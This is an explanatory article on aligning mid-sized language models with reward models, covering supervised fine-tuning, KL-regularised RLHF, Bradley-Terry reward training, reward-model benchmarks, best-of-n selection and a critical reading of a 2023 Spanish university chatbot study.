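# Aligning mid-sized language models with reward models and reinforcement learning

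## Mid-sized language models and the claim that rewards can align them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. To write text, software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

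Aligning a language model means bringing its answers closer to what people want. A common method gives whole answers a numerical score, called a reward, and favours the high-scoring ones, either by choosing among finished answers or by training the model further. This method became famous with ChatGPT and other very large models. Mid-sized models, here those with roughly 100 million to 14 billion parameters, know less and reason less well, and whether rewards help them understand and answer better is a separate question.

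### From predicting text to answering questions

The likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" because its training text includes lists of questions. This can happen even if the model has learned the answer, and increasing its size alone does not fix the problem. When Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model with 405 billion parameters, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described below, answered in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

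Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data are now conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers around each turn, and only the tokens of the answer count towards the training signal. Lambert suggests an exercise that shows the effect on OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and prints malformed markers; after a few hundred training steps on a set of human-written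 examples, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops. Developers keep the adjustments small to avoid damaging what the model learned in pretraining. For the OLMo 2 models, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT datasets have grown from the roughly 13,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 to about a million examples in the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024.

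SFT pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular answer for each prompt. If one fluent answer is much better than another, the data doesn't record the difference or include examples of what to avoid. Rewards provide a way to compare answers during training.

### Policy, reward, preference pair and KL divergence

Suppose a user asks "How many moons does Mars have?" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the model can give only two answers:

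- A: "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos."
- B: "Mars has three moons, and the largest is Titan."

After SFT, the model gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt is called the model's policy. A person who reads both answers and picks A produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The reward is a number assigned to a prompt and answer together, such as 1 for A and 0 for B. Since nobody can rate every answer by hand, developers usually fit a reward model to many preference pairs and use it to score new answers.

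The average reward of the starting policy is 0.4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's parameters to raise that average. The setting is simpler than in most reinforcement learning, where a long chain of decisions changes the situation the learner faces. Lambert explains that in RLHF the whole answer usually counts as one action, which earns one reward and does not affect which prompt comes next.

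Suppose training raises the probability of A to 0.8. The average reward is now 0.8, and the policy has moved away from its starting point. KL divergence measures how far. For a prompt x, with π for the trained policy and π_ref for the starting one, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. In the example that makes 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm, and the value is zero only when the two policies agree. A real model can give an astronomical number of answers, so software estimates the sum from samples.

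The distance matters because a reward model only approximates human judgment and can give high scores to bad text that is far from the answers it was fitted on. RLHF therefore usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. If β is 0.5, moving from 0.4 to 0.8 raises this objective from 0.4 to about 0.63 (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.33). If β is 2, the same move lowers it to about 0.13, so training would settle much closer to the start.

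### The claim

Navarrete-Parra, Uc-Cetina and Reyes-Magaña (2023), in *Aligning a medium-size GPT model in English to a small closed domain*, write that mid-sized language models lack coherence, sometimes invent facts, and have not been trained to follow instructions. As a remedy, they propose combining reinforcement learning with human preferences, which they say makes it possible to fine-tune "not-too-giant" pretrained models to understand a wider range of language and respond more accurately to users.

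This sentence is more confident than its support warrants. It comes at the end of the paper's background section and is inferred from earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, who fitted a reward model to human choices and trained GPT-2 against it for summarization and other tasks. The paper's own experiment, a Spanish question-answering chatbot, used a reward network to pick among sampled answers and never trained the language model on the reward. The claim therefore needs evidence from other work, with separate evidence for each of its two halves.

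The 2023 LIMA paper supports a serious argument against the half of the claim about understanding. It proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a reward could make a mid-sized model's answers more presentable without improving its understanding. Lambert partly agrees. He describes post-training (SFT, RLHF and related stages) as largely drawing out what the base model already holds, at least when the recipe is light. The gain can still be large. OLMoE Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, went from an average of 35 to 48 on a set of popular benchmarks when its developers updated only the post-training.

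But he rejects the view that all this is superficial. Pretrained models that undergo reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. The reward there is verifiable, computed by checking the answer against a known solution. He is more modest about training on human preferences, which he says mostly changes style and improves ability less. Whether the 2023 claim is true may therefore depend on the kind of reward, which the claim does not specify.

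### What counts as a better answer

The claim also doesn't distinguish between several meanings of "better". People may prefer the new answers, the answers may be correct more often, the model may be more accurate at finding what a question asks for in a passage, or it may behave more honestly and safely. Researchers measure these in different ways, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

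The standard measure of preference is the human win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins when judges see its answer and another model's answer to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used it as their main measure for InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3 after SFT and RLHF. In their best-known result, people preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The judges were part of a team of about 40 contractors who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so win rates reflect a good deal of individual taste. The judges were also rating replies to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a judge may misread what the user meant. A judge who does not look up the facts can also prefer a false answer that is stated confidently.

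Correctness seems easier to measure, because one can compare the answer with a reference. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as the reference, usually after small clean-ups such as removing punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference for the question about Mars is "two moons", Answer A above is correct but fails exact match, and its F1 is 0.44 because only two of its seven words match. The wrong answer "three moons" gets an F1 of 0.5. Both measures can therefore give low scores to correct answers from a chat model that has learned to reply in full, polite sentences. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues raise a similar objection to BLEU, an older measure that counts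 shared word sequences, because one question can have more acceptable answers than a handful of references can cover.

Tests of reading comprehension such as SQuAD and DROP supply a passage and a question about it, and commonly use the same two scores. They need separate treatment because a model can answer a factual question from memory and can misread a passage on a subject it knows well. Tests of general knowledge such as MMLU are mostly multiple-choice and report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. This avoids the wording problem, but the model never has to write an answer. With four options, guessing yields 25% accuracy, and many older mid-sized models score so close to that level that the test could hardly register an improvement.

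Public datasets favour classification and question answering because these tasks are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models in the data of Ouyang and colleagues. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two large collections of public tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the InstructGPT model of the same size to these fine-tuned models in nearly four comparisons out of five.

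Honesty is the hardest of these to measure. Judging whether a statement is dishonest requires knowing what the speaker believes, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that nobody can read off a language model's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, in two ways. One was the rate of invented information in tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text; it was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The other was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They concede that these measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means. Because a model that replies "I have no comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful, they also report how often answers are both truthful and informative. For safety, they first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone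 would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

InstructGPT's TruthfulQA results are a reason for caution about mid-sized models. The larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. People had nevertheless preferred its answers to those of a model over a hundred times larger.

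Because human judges are slow and expensive, many researchers now use a strong language model to compare answers. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two widely used tests of chat quality, work this way. An automatic judge is cheap and repeatable, but its judgments are still preferences, and it can share biases with the models it grades, such as favoring long answers. Lambert notes that a few thousand fine-tuning examples can raise scores on such tests substantially, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities.

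### How large "mid-sized" is, and why anyone aligns such models

The model in the 2023 claim was the medium version of DialoGPT, a conversational descendant of GPT-2 with about 345 million parameters. By 2026, "mid-sized" usually meant between 1 and 14 billion. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* uses the word for a model of 12 billion parameters that runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Definitions of "small" also vary. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models inside a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters, while *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites a survey that uses a range of 100 million to 5 billion. Parameter counts also depend on what is included. Google's Gemma 4 models for phones are named E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective" because the count leaves out large lookup tables that add to the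 total but take little computation to use.

Models about the size of the old DialoGPT are still released, mainly for research. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five pretrained models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight graphics processors and answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. The largest model in Pythia, a comparable research series from 2023, has 12 billion parameters and scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The tests are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a result should be reported with its year as well as its model size, because a 1-billion-parameter model in 2026 has far more ability for a reward to draw out than one had in 2022.

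People accept the weaknesses of these models for practical reasons. The largest models need several high-end graphics processors to run, so users have to send their text to a remote server. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that users may not want to do this with private messages, and that running models of 1 or 3 billion parameters on the phone saves the provider the cost of servers. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) cites privacy rules and operating costs as reasons for organisations to keep both the model and the sensitive data on their premises. Some everyday products already use local models. Chrome summarises pages locally with Gemini Nano, and Apple Intelligence runs on the device. *As We May Search* (2026) places such systems in the range of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

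Models of that size also fail in their own ways. *Less Is More* reports that a small model asked for a short piece of structured data in JSON, a format that other software can read, may wrap it in formatting marks, translate the field names into another language or break off in the middle. It may also return valid JSON with the wrong values. A program can catch most of the formatting faults, but it needs the right answer to detect wrong values.

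## How a reward model learns to score answers

A program can check whether a model's output is valid JSON, but no simple program can check whether an explanation is clear or a summary is fair. Developers score answers of that kind with a reward model fitted to people's judgments.

### From comparisons to a single number

Developers start with a set of prompts and a language model, usually one that has already gone through SFT. They sample several answers to each prompt and ask people which are better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with a labeler ranking four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

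Developers then turn a language model into the reward model by replacing its last layer. That layer converts the model's internal state, a long list of numbers computed from the text so far, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The replacement is much smaller and converts the same state into a single number. The rest of the network keeps its parameters, so the reward model starts with what the language model learned about text and only has to learn which answers people prefer. It processes the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, and the new layer produces the score at the last token. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that a special marker at the end of the text improved accuracy. They suspect that without the marker the model also has to guess whether the text is over, since one or two more words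 can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The last step is to fit the scores to the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this and took less computation, since the model had to run only once per answer.

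### The Bradley-Terry loss

Fitting requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Most reward models of this kind use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score pulls ahead. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

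loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model gives 1.2 to the correct answer about the moons of Mars, which the labeler preferred, and 0.2 to the wrong one, the difference is 1. The probability of the labeler's choice is then σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the wrong answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

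Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(difference). This factor is 0.27 in the example, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and only 0.02 when the preferred answer scores 4 points higher. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates therefore have the most influence on training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls an implicit form of hard-example mining.

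The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Adding a different amount for each prompt would not change the loss either, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 0.8 on another. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labelers' own example answers averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the scores as absolute measurements.

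The rule also makes assumptions about people, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several that fail. The formula doesn't let a person judge two answers equally good. It assumes consistency, so no set of scores can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also combines helpfulness, accuracy and safety into one number, which forces a trade-off between them. Even so, the probabilities can be quite accurate on familiar material. When Askell and colleagues tested their models on pairs of summaries, the predicted probabilities matched how often people chose each summary well for every model size except the smallest.

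### Where the labels come from

Developers can also train a reward model on ratings. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 90 questions, and a person rated each answer between 0 and 1. They added the 90 original answers with a rating of 1, which made 540 examples for a small network. They used the same 90 correct answers as the validation set, so they could check whether right answers scored high, but they say it was difficult to assess whether wrong answers scored low. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses ratings from 1 to 5 to train PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters that compares an answer with a reference answer.

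Ratings are only useful if everyone uses the scale in the same way, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons because they could not hold people and AI judges to the same rating standard.

Researchers can get free comparisons from votes on public websites. Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by scoring each answer on its upvotes and whether the asker had accepted it. They built another 1.1 million from Reddit comments. They trained models on these pairs first, then on a small set of task-specific comparisons. When the second stage used only 500 pairs, training on the website pairs first clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones.

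Damaged text is another easy source of comparison pairs, because the better version is known in advance. Askell and colleagues took 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. Researchers can also create the faults themselves. To get wrong answers for *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to include subtle factual errors, and produced off-topic answers by altering the prompt before a model answered it. Such data is limited to the faults somebody thought to introduce.

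Many recent datasets rely on AI judges, which are cheap enough to label millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs and measured how much each kind of labeling added to a reward model's average benchmark score. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, and human labeling added 2.3. AI judges did 0.9 points better when the prompt included similar pairs that people had already labeled. In a separate comparison, labelers who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those with guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. Adding 12 million pairs without any such checking did not improve on the starting model.

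### How far people agree

Inconsistency in people's choices limits how accurately a reward model can predict them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose judgments were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose data they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something these labelers shared, though the labelers were contractors from the same vendors and had followed the same instructions.

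An accuracy of 72.4% is better than it sounds, because labelers agree with each other only 72.6% of the time, which puts the highest possible accuracy well below 100%. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeler about 73% of the time if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, or about 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

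Annotators disagree partly because of carelessness and partly because their tastes differ. When Askell and colleagues had crowd workers compare chat models of different sizes, the workers' choices clearly separated the models up to 13 billion parameters but hardly distinguished 13 billion from 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the workers' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. Differences in taste are harder to remove through training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can predict the preferences of particular people, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three domains. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the 1-billion-parameter version in two domains and lost to it in the third.

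*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the effect of bad labels by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a preference dataset. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the two answers. A model with 2 billion parameters showed the same drop when 33% were swapped. Accuracy did not fall at the same rate as the gap, so a developer who measures only accuracy can miss the damage. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer.

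### Ranking compared with imitation

With labels this noisy, an alternative is to skip the comparisons and train the language model on good answers. Askell and colleagues tested this in 2021 on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For each task, they trained one copy of a model to imitate the better text in every pair and another to score both texts with the loss above. They then compared how well the two copies picked the better text in new pairs. The imitating copy did not produce a score, so they ranked texts by the average log-probability it assigned to their tokens.

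The scoring models were far more accurate than models trained by imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging summaries, and their lead tended to grow with size. The two methods performed about equally when answers were plainly right or wrong, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive. When quality varies continuously, imitation has to discard all but the best examples or learn to copy mediocre ones, while a scoring model can still learn from a comparison between two mediocre answers.

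The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it has limits. The imitation models may have done well on code because they had already trained on a lot of Python. The experiments measured how well models recognise good text, and Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion but did not test this in the paper.

### Small reward models in 2025 and 2026

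Researchers compare reward models on shared tests. *RewardBench* (2024) has about 3,000 items on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A model's accuracy is how often it scores the chosen answer higher, and random guessing would get 50%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) takes most of its prompts from unpublished conversations with real users. In most of its domains, the model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would get 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

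Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 26 million of their pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the models' scores in percent, with an older 70-billion-parameter model for comparison. The last column is the average across seven benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
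| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 1 billion | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
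| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

With better data, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on average than one forty times its size. Size still matters within the series, and more for some skills than others. Between the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 versions, accuracy in mathematics rose only from 72% to 77%, but accuracy at spotting factual errors rose from 58% to 80%. The widest gap, from 34 to 73, was on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones.

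Even smaller models can do well on narrow tasks. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built the TinyRM models from ModernBERT, a network that processes text in both directions and fills in blanks instead of writing continuations. Given a prompt and two answers, a TinyRM model fills in the number of the better answer. Three specialists of 400 million parameters each, for chat, reasoning and safety, together reached 86.4% on RewardBench. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three areas reached 75.6%, below the 78.4% of three 150-million-parameter specialists. Pan notes that these figures are not directly comparable with official ones, because a standard reward model scores each answer separately. Specialisation also helps in programming. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of its reward model for code scored 82.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style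 misleads a reward model, against 81.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

### Reward models that write a verdict

The models in the table are scalar reward models, because they output only a number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and produces its judgment as text. *GRAM* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt contains the question, two answers and an instruction to reply "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. The probability of the label serves as the score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) outlines another version, which asks whether a single answer is right and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. A generative reward model can also write out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

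Written reasoning gives a developer something to inspect, but each token adds compute, whereas a scalar model needs only one pass. *CAMEL* (2026) and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) are both attempts to combine the two approaches. *CAMEL* makes a quick judgment first, and its confidence in that judgment determines whether it writes a longer reflection.

A developer can use an ordinary chat model as a generative judge without training it, but this works badly for small models. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2. The models averaged 17% accuracy when they rated each answer separately, 20% when they compared answers in pairs and 21% when they ranked all four answers at once, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

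Much of this weakness comes from a lack of training. On the part of the test about staying on topic, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters picked the right answer about 20% of the time as an untrained judge, while the Skywork model built on it reached 79%. Wang and colleagues found a partial remedy that requires no preference data. They show the small model only the answer, ask it to infer the instruction, and use the word overlap (F1) between the inferred and real instructions as the reward. This raised the average over the four parts to 34.5%. Most of the gain came from off-topic answers. On factual errors the method reached only 28%, barely better than chance, presumably because a false answer can reveal the original question as clearly as a true one.

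Large reasoning models are much better judges. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues on JudgeBench, which uses difficult pairs of answers with objectively correct verdicts, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86% at its highest setting. Liu and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80%, doing better than o3-mini on knowledge questions but much worse on reasoning.

### What a benchmark score establishes

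A reward model with a high benchmark score usually ranks good answers above bad ones, for the kinds of prompt and fault in the test. This is useful for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were a much weaker guide for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and Malik and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a prerequisite but "not sufficient".

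Scores on the older RewardBench support even weaker conclusions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% often brought no improvement on other tests. Of the 20 best open models they examined on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had trained on very similar data, so the leaderboard had come to reflect one way of building reward models more than general skill at judging answers.

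## Choosing the best of several answers with a reward model

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the language model as it is. Best-of-n sampling has three steps:

1. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, each sampled independently.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The software returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

A developer can add this procedure to any finished model, and can replace the reward model later without retraining anything. Best-of-n also suits reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because it compares only answers to the same prompt, and the loss makes only those answers' scores comparable.

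With n = 10, the language model has to write ten answers to every question and the reward model has to process all ten, for as long as the system is in use. A server can generate the answers in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the total computation still grows in proportion to n. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so generating ten answers with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating one with a similar 10-billion-parameter model. Anyone who chose a small model to save money therefore has to weigh best-of-n against using a larger one.

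*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also analyses a variant that keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If one answer in five passes, the variant needs five samples on average. It raises the reward more than best-of-n does for the same amount of computation, but best-of-n raises the reward more for the same distance from the original model.

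### How far selection moves the policy

The parameters stay fixed, but the answers that reach the user follow a different distribution from the model's own. Best-of-n is therefore a new policy, and its KL divergence from the original one has a simple limit:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 this gives 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats.

The formula can be derived from the answers' ranks alone. An answer's rank u is the share of the model's own answers that score lower. If no two answers tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability, the ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1). When n is 10, this factor is 10 at the top rank and about 0.02 at the middle rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the returned answers,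 which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Under these conditions the formula is exact, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) confirm in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. In a real model, some answers can have a high probability, and Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier papers had treated it as an equality. The bound is nearly exact when n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, and loose when the best answer is already common.

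The question about the moons of Mars is an extreme case, with only two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.4. A perfect reward model choosing among ten samples fails only if all ten are wrong, so the probability of a correct answer rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994. The actual KL divergence is 0.88 nats and can never exceed ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, while the formula's value grows without limit as more samples are drawn. Beirami and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France. Comparisons that relied on the formula have therefore tended to overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original model.

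The win rate of best-of-n over the original model also has a limit. Suppose the model writes n + 1 answers, and one picked at random serves as its ordinary reply. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the other n beats the ordinary reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This assumes that the reward model used for selection also decides which answer wins, and people may disagree with its scores. The last column of the table gives the chance that the n samples include a particular answer that the model gives with 1% probability.

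| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most | Chance of finding a 1% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### A Spanish chatbot for a university course

Navarrete-Parra and colleagues, whose 2023 paper contains the claim about "not-too-giant" models, used this kind of selection in a chatbot that answers frequent questions about an undergraduate computing course at their university in Yucatán. They started from the medium version of DialoGPT, which has 345 million parameters. Zhang, Sun and colleagues had trained it on English conversations from Reddit (*DialoGPT*, 2019).

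Navarrete-Parra and colleagues first taught DialoGPT Spanish. They automatically translated 110,000 examples from Reddit conversations of 2006 and 2007 and fine-tuned the model on them for four hours. They could not check the translations by hand. Then they fine-tuned the model for another ten minutes on 90 pairs of questions and answers about the course. All of this ran on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

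They then fitted the reward model to 540 rated answers, made up of five samples for each question plus the 90 originals. The model was a small feed-forward network, which passes its input through a few layers in sequence. Its input was one list of numbers for the question and one for the answer, each the sum of DialoGPT's internal representations (embeddings) of the individual tokens. A sum doesn't depend on order, so if these embeddings carry no information about position, a sentence and the same words shuffled give the network the same input.

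The paper describes two different ways of using the reward to choose answers. In the prose, the system scores N candidates for the next token and keeps the best, which would steer the answer word by word. In the printed algorithm, the system writes N complete answers, scores each as a whole and returns the one with the highest score. This second procedure is best-of-n, with N set to 10 in the tests. The algorithm also contains an error if read literally, because it adds every new token to the question and never resets it, so the second candidate would continue from the end of the first.

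Under either description, the reward is used only to choose among answers. The title and introduction mention reinforcement learning, but DialoGPT's only training was the two rounds of fine-tuning on example text.

The tests compared three ways of producing an answer. The first was filtered sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely options. The second used the same sampling to generate 10 answers and chose the one the reward model scored highest. The third was beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers (six in these tests) and extends them. Perplexity measures how well a model's probabilities predict a text, and lower is better.

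| Method | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered sampling | 20.70 | 8.49 |
| Filtered sampling with reward selection | 16.99 | 6.20 |
| Beam search | 7.82 | 12.09 |

A person also reviewed the answers for coherence and relevance, and preferred those chosen using the reward. Some of these were copied word for word from the 90 pairs. Others fitted the user's question but contained invented facts, and the rest were mostly gibberish, with repeated words and made-up verb forms. In one published example, the chatbot told a user that the course teaches C, Java and Python.

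### What the chatbot experiment supports

The two automatic measures give conflicting results, and neither deserves much weight. BLEU gives higher scores to answers that copy the wording of the reference texts. Zhang and colleagues also saw it fall slightly when they picked the best of 16 replies from the English DialoGPT, although the chosen replies were more varied and scored higher on two other measures of overlap. On the same test, a DialoGPT model using beam search got a higher BLEU score than real human replies. The drop in BLEU from 20.70 to 16.99 is therefore weak evidence that selection made the Spanish answers worse.

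The perplexity result is hard to interpret. Selecting among answers does not change the probabilities that DialoGPT assigns to tokens, so its perplexity on a fixed set of correct answers would be the same with and without the reward. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues nevertheless take the result to mean that the reward produces a better probability distribution. The reported difference presumably comes from measuring perplexity on the generated answers, in which case it shows that the selected answers were more predictable, though they could still be false.

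That leaves the human review, which one person did. The paper doesn't report how many answers this person read, whether they knew which method had produced each one, or what share of the answers were good, invented or incoherent, with or without the reward. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues write that selection gave more correct answers than plain sampling and call the improvement slight, but a reader can't calculate its size.

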